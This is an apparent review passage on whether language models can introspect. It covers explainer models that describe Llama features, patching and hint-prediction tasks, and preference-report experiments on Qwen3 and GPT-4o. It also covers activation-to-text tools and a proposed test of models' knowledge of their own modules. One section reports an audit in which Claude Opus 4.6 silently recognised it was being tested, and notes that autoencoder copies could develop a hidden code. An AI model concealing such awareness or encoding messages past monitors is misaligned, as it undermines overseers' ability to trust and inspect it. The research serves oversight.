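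For the first kind of question, they inserted the feature's direction into the prompt in place of a word, in a question such as "What does ___ mean at layer 12?", and the copy had to describe the feature. They tested it on 1,550 features that were not in its training data. A language model rated how well each description matched the one in the database, from 0 to 100.

For the second measure, which did not need a reference description, another language model read the new description and predicted where in a text the direction would be active. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, times 100. Li and colleagues trained the explainers only on single features, but they also used this measure to test them on complete activations. All the explainers in the table describe Llama-3.1-8B.

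| Explainer | Features: match with the database | Complete activations: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B (the previous version) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the chat version) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, starting with a translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, starting without one | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
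| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained copy did much better than a method that finds the nearest training feature and repeats its description, so training taught it more than a list of examples. Its scores may be too low, because many descriptions in the database are poor. For example, the database describes one feature as responding to technical terms about computation, but the feature responds to phrases like "rather than". The trained copy correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts. Li and colleagues checked 100 descriptions that had received the lowest rating and attributed only about 27 solely to mistakes by the explainer. The others had another possible explanation, such as a bad reference description or a feature that is almost never active.

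### What a tie with a relative means

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because a model explains itself better than other models explain it. But Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's features as accurately as Llama-3.1-8B did. This doesn't fit the conclusion well, since the two models have different weights. When Gemma 2 9B was the model being explained, its chat version scored 57.1, higher than Gemma 2 9B itself (43.5) and Llama-3.1-8B (34.5).

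The best explainers have activations that resemble those of the model they explain. On the same text, the activations of Llama-3-8B were 97 percent similar to those of Llama-3.1-8B by one measure, compared with 85 percent for the chat version and 0.1 percent for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues also report this pattern and consider the similarity the likely reason these models explain better.

Singh and colleagues object that an advantage of this kind follows from the architecture. A model's layers already work with vectors in its own representational space, where each direction has a certain meaning. Another model uses different directions for the same meanings, so it first has to learn how the two spaces correspond. They therefore don't count the advantage as evidence of introspection, since the model only has to process the vector like any other.

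The results for Llama-3.1-70B support this objection. Its activations have twice as many numbers as those of Llama-3.1-8B, so Li and colleagues added a matrix that converts the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's. They tested one version that started with random values and another that they had first trained to predict the 70B model's activations from the 8B model's on the same text. This initial training raised the match with the database from 63.9 to 74.1, close to the 76.2 that Llama-3.1-8B achieved on its own features. With a suitable conversion, a different model can therefore describe the features nearly as well as the model they come from.

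The speed of learning also fits the objection. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final match with the database, while Qwen3-8B reached 35 percent of its own final match. Qwen would be expected to learn more slowly if it had to learn the translation along with the task.

The gap on complete activations is harder to dismiss, since the 70B model scored only 33.8 even with a translation. But the translated activations had a similarity of only 21 percent to the 70B model's own, and a better translation might close more of the gap. Until someone tries one, the feature results show only that a model and its close relatives can decode its activations with little training, not that the model has information about itself that an observer with a good translation would lack.

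The task also requires less than describing a module. The researchers found the feature and gave it to the model, so the model never had to locate anything inside itself. When Li and colleagues left out the number of the layer the feature came from, or gave a wrong one, about three-quarters of the words in the descriptions stayed the same. The model seems to treat the direction much as it would an unfamiliar word with a recognisable meaning, rather than as a part with a place in a network.

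### Predicting the effects of a change

For the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues compared only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are not closely related, so nobody knows whether a more closely related model would do as well on them. The table gives the percentage of completely correct answers.

| Question | Model to explain | By itself | By the other model | By itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
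| Replaced activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Replaced activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

In the patching task, the model completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" from a list of options. The researchers replaced the model's activation at one word, in a block of eight or nine layers, with the activation from a sentence about Rome. The explainer received the sentence, the position, the layers and the inserted vector, and had to predict whether the answer would change and what it would be.

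Most of the Qwen explainer's success must come from something other than examining the activation. When the researchers trained Qwen on the same questions without the activation vector, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, which is still better than Llama's score with the vector.

One candidate is the position of the change. In Llama, replacing the activation at the last word of the subject changed the answer in 94 percent of test cases in the first eight layers, but in only 27 percent in the last eight. The published counts imply that a rule based only on the block of layers and whether the word belongs to the subject, the relation, the original answer or the other options would score about 74 at predicting whether the answer changes, on the researchers' scale where 100 is perfect. The trained Llama scored 77.5 with the vector and 73.9 without it. A small table that any observer could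 compile would therefore capture much of what Llama learned about whether an answer changes, though predicting the new answer takes more than this.

In the hint task, the model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "The answer is B". The explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint. Before training, Qwen predicted that its answer would change in only 8.6 percent of cases, but it changed in about two-thirds of all cases. After training, Qwen did far better than Llama.

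Here the activations play no part in the question, and the model can succeed simply by ignoring the hint and answering the question. Qwen's answer will usually be what Qwen would have said, including its mistakes, whereas Llama has to predict another model's mistakes. Singh and colleagues call this route *self-simulation* in their discussion of an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues. They accept that it involves privileged access, because the answer depends on the model's own computation. But it doesn't require the model to represent that computation. Similarly, someone can predict whether they will like a dish by imagining the taste, without knowing anything about how taste works.

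### Learning a rule from choices and then reporting it

A stricter test is to train a new rule into a model using only examples, then ask the model what the rule is. Singh and colleagues regard an experiment of this kind by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result on self-report. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 invented people, for example between two flats. Each person had random weights for five attributes, such as price or size, and these weights never appeared in the training data.

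When Plunkett and colleagues later asked the models how much weight they had given each attribute, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best explained the models' choices. Models without this training gave answers unrelated to the weights, so common sense about what people like could not produce the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choice that the further training had not covered. It also improved the models' reports about preferences that no one had trained into them, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The models therefore learned something more general than a list of weights.

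The experiment could not show where the reports came from. Training on choices might have given a model separate knowledge about each person, which it retrieves when asked, while its choices depend on something else.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined this in open models, mainly Qwen3. One of their characters is Gregor Samsa, who has to choose a washing machine. The value of each machine is a weighted sum:

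value = sum over attributes of (weight × position of the machine within the attribute's range, from 0 to 1)

Suppose there are only two attributes, and Gregor's weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price. Machine A is quiet but expensive, at 0.2 for noise and 0.8 for price, so its value is −20 − 32 = −52. Machine B is at 0.7 for noise and 0.1 for price, so its value is −70 − 4 = −74, and the correct choice is A. Each example includes only the two machines and the correct choice, so the model has to infer the weights from many examples.

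The researchers then estimated the weights behind the model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model to state them. In a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, the choices became accurate long before the reports did:

| Checkpoint | Correlation between choices and Gregor-style hidden weights | Correlation between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

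The training did not reward accurate reports. At the earlier checkpoint, the model used the rule but could hardly describe it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku could add without being able to describe how. At the later checkpoint, the model could both use the rule and describe it.

Not every model showed this delay. In some runs, the 31-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 learned to report its preferences accurately, and its choices and reports improved together. In the other runs, its reports stayed poor. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well as the 32-billion-weight model but never learned to report accurately, and two of them gave reports that were negatively correlated with their choices. Qwen's early reports were also much better when the researchers let it reason in writing before answering, possibly because it could work out its preferences by considering what it would choose,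 but they tested this in only one training run.

### Where the rule has to be

Atkinson and colleagues trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights in every layer, and left the model's original weights unchanged, so they could locate the learned preferences by switching off the adapter layer by layer. This affected the model's choices and reports about five or six layers earlier in the network at the later checkpoint than at the first, which means the preferences had moved towards the input during training.

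To test whether the location of the trained layers itself matters, they used Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers. With an adapter in every layer, the model had learned to choose well but not to report its preferences accurately. When they restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. When they restricted it to later layers, the correlation between reports and choices was about zero or negative. The number of trainable weights can't explain this difference, because restricting training to later layers also reduces that number.

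This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's ability to report information depends on where the information is, because Atkinson and colleagues controlled the location and observed how the reports changed. The other studies compared models or layers without changing them.

They offer a plausible explanation. If the parts that turn knowledge into words read the residual stream at layer 20, for example, a preference that enters at layer 15 will be there in time, but one that enters at layer 30 can influence only what happens later, such as the final choice between A and B. This is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not identify the parts that produce the report, and they don't know why the preferences moved to earlier layers.

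### Do choices and reports share a cause?

If a report comes from the preferences that drive the choices, both should depend on the same parts. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of very small adapters. They trained both adapters in a pair on the same data to instill the same new character's preferences, but built one on the earlier checkpoint, where reports are inaccurate, and the other on the later checkpoint, where they are accurate. They kept only the pairs in which both adapters produced good choices but only one produced accurate reports.

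For each adapter, they used attribution patching to estimate how much each part contributed to choices and to reports. They compared the two lists of scores using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in inaccurate ones.

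Since attribution scores are only estimates, the researchers also ran a causal test. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to restore the same share of the effect.

This makes it less likely that the reports come from a separate store of knowledge, a possibility that Plunkett and colleagues had left open. But the two groups of adapters also use different checkpoints, and the later checkpoint had three times as much training. To avoid this problem, the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier checkpoint alone. Characters whose reports were more accurate showed more similarity between the two tasks, but the correlation was only 0.20, and the confidence interval (0.006 to 0.375) nearly included zero. The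 scores of the two groups of adapters also overlap. High similarity is some evidence that a model's report is accurate, but low similarity is weak evidence about an individual model.

A model that gives an accurate report with low similarity might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, which gives the right answer through a process unconnected to its choices. Checking only whether reports are true would not detect such a model.

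Such reports may not even be about the model. The model has to report how much weight it gave each attribute, but it was choosing on behalf of a character. It may have learned that Gregor Samsa dislikes noise, and that fact could determine both his choice of washing machine and the weight the model reports. The report would then be true and have the same cause as the choice, but the fact behind it would be about Gregor, not the model's own processing. Shared computation is therefore evidence that a report has the right cause, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own rule as a rule.

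### Tools that put activations into words

Researchers can also turn a model's internal states into text without relying on the model's own report. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. When a model writes down less of its thinking, monitoring has to rely more on its activations.

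*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to read a model's activations, the *natural language autoencoder*. The autoencoder consists of two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Unlike the method of Li and colleagues, this needs no database of correct descriptions.

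In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. For instance, they revealed a user's occupation when the conversation only hinted at it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also showed cases where the model had recognised a test but its output did not mention it. Other methods confirmed these cases.

However, the training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not directly for being true. The two copies could in principle come to use certain phrases as a code, so independent checks such as those in the audit are essential.

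The *Jacobian lens* is a simpler tool that finds the concepts in a model's middle layers. It uses gradients to estimate how activations in one layer affect what comes later, and averages these estimates over many positions in texts to produce one matrix per layer. Some positions have very noisy gradients that distort the average. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, this version more reliably found the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

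Both tools describe what an activation contains at one moment. While a model calculates (4 + 5) × 3, they might reveal the concept "nine". They would not reveal that the model reached it by combining a rough size with a last digit, or that the same parts help it work out the year of a citation. That information is in the weights and the connections between parts. The descriptions also come from a copy of the model that has had extra training, so even a successful one isn't a report by the original model.

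### The missing test

In published work, no one appears to have asked a model to name, group or compare its own modules and then checked the answers by ablation. Li and colleagues asked about single features and single changes, and Atkinson and colleagues asked about the content of one rule at a time. Neither team asked how two parts of the model relate.

A model could answer many questions about its own features and rules by working through a few examples, so a good test needs two versions of a model that behave identically but have different modules.

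Researchers could start by teaching one model several pairs of rules for invented symbols, using only examples. In the *shared* version, both rules in a pair would depend on the same group of neurons, while in the *separate* version, each rule would have its own group. Researchers might produce the two versions with adapters that can change only certain neurons, or with a training penalty like that of Golechha and colleagues. They would have to check that both versions give the same answers to the same problems. They would also have to confirm the difference by ablation, since removing a group should damage both rules in the shared version but only one in the separate version.

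They could then ask each version, "If you lost the ability to apply the first rule, could you still apply the second?" The correct answer is no for the shared version and yes for the separate one. An observer who saw only the models' answers to problems could do no better than guess, however many answers it saw. A model that simulated itself but considered only the results would have the same difficulty, because both versions produce the same results. To answer correctly, a model would have to use some internal difference between the versions.

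Without special training, a model would probably fail, as Qwen and Llama did on the much easier questions about their own activations. Researchers could train it on some pairs of rules and test it on others. They would need to vary the layers, the types of rule and the number of neurons independently of the correct answer, so that the model couldn't rely on a shortcut like the one in the patching task. If Atkinson and colleagues are right about location, questions about modules in early layers should be easier for the model to answer.

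Correct yes-or-no answers could still come from a learned label, as in Ferrara's fine-tuned model. A harder test would ask the model to sort ten rules into groups that depend on the same neurons. Researchers could compare its groups with those they find by ablation, using the index Han and colleagues used to compare groups of tasks. They could also test whether the model uses the information for anything else, by telling it that internal damage had made its last few answers under the first rule wrong. A model that represents its modules as objects should then double-check its answers under the second rule if the two rules share neurons, but not if they use separate ones.
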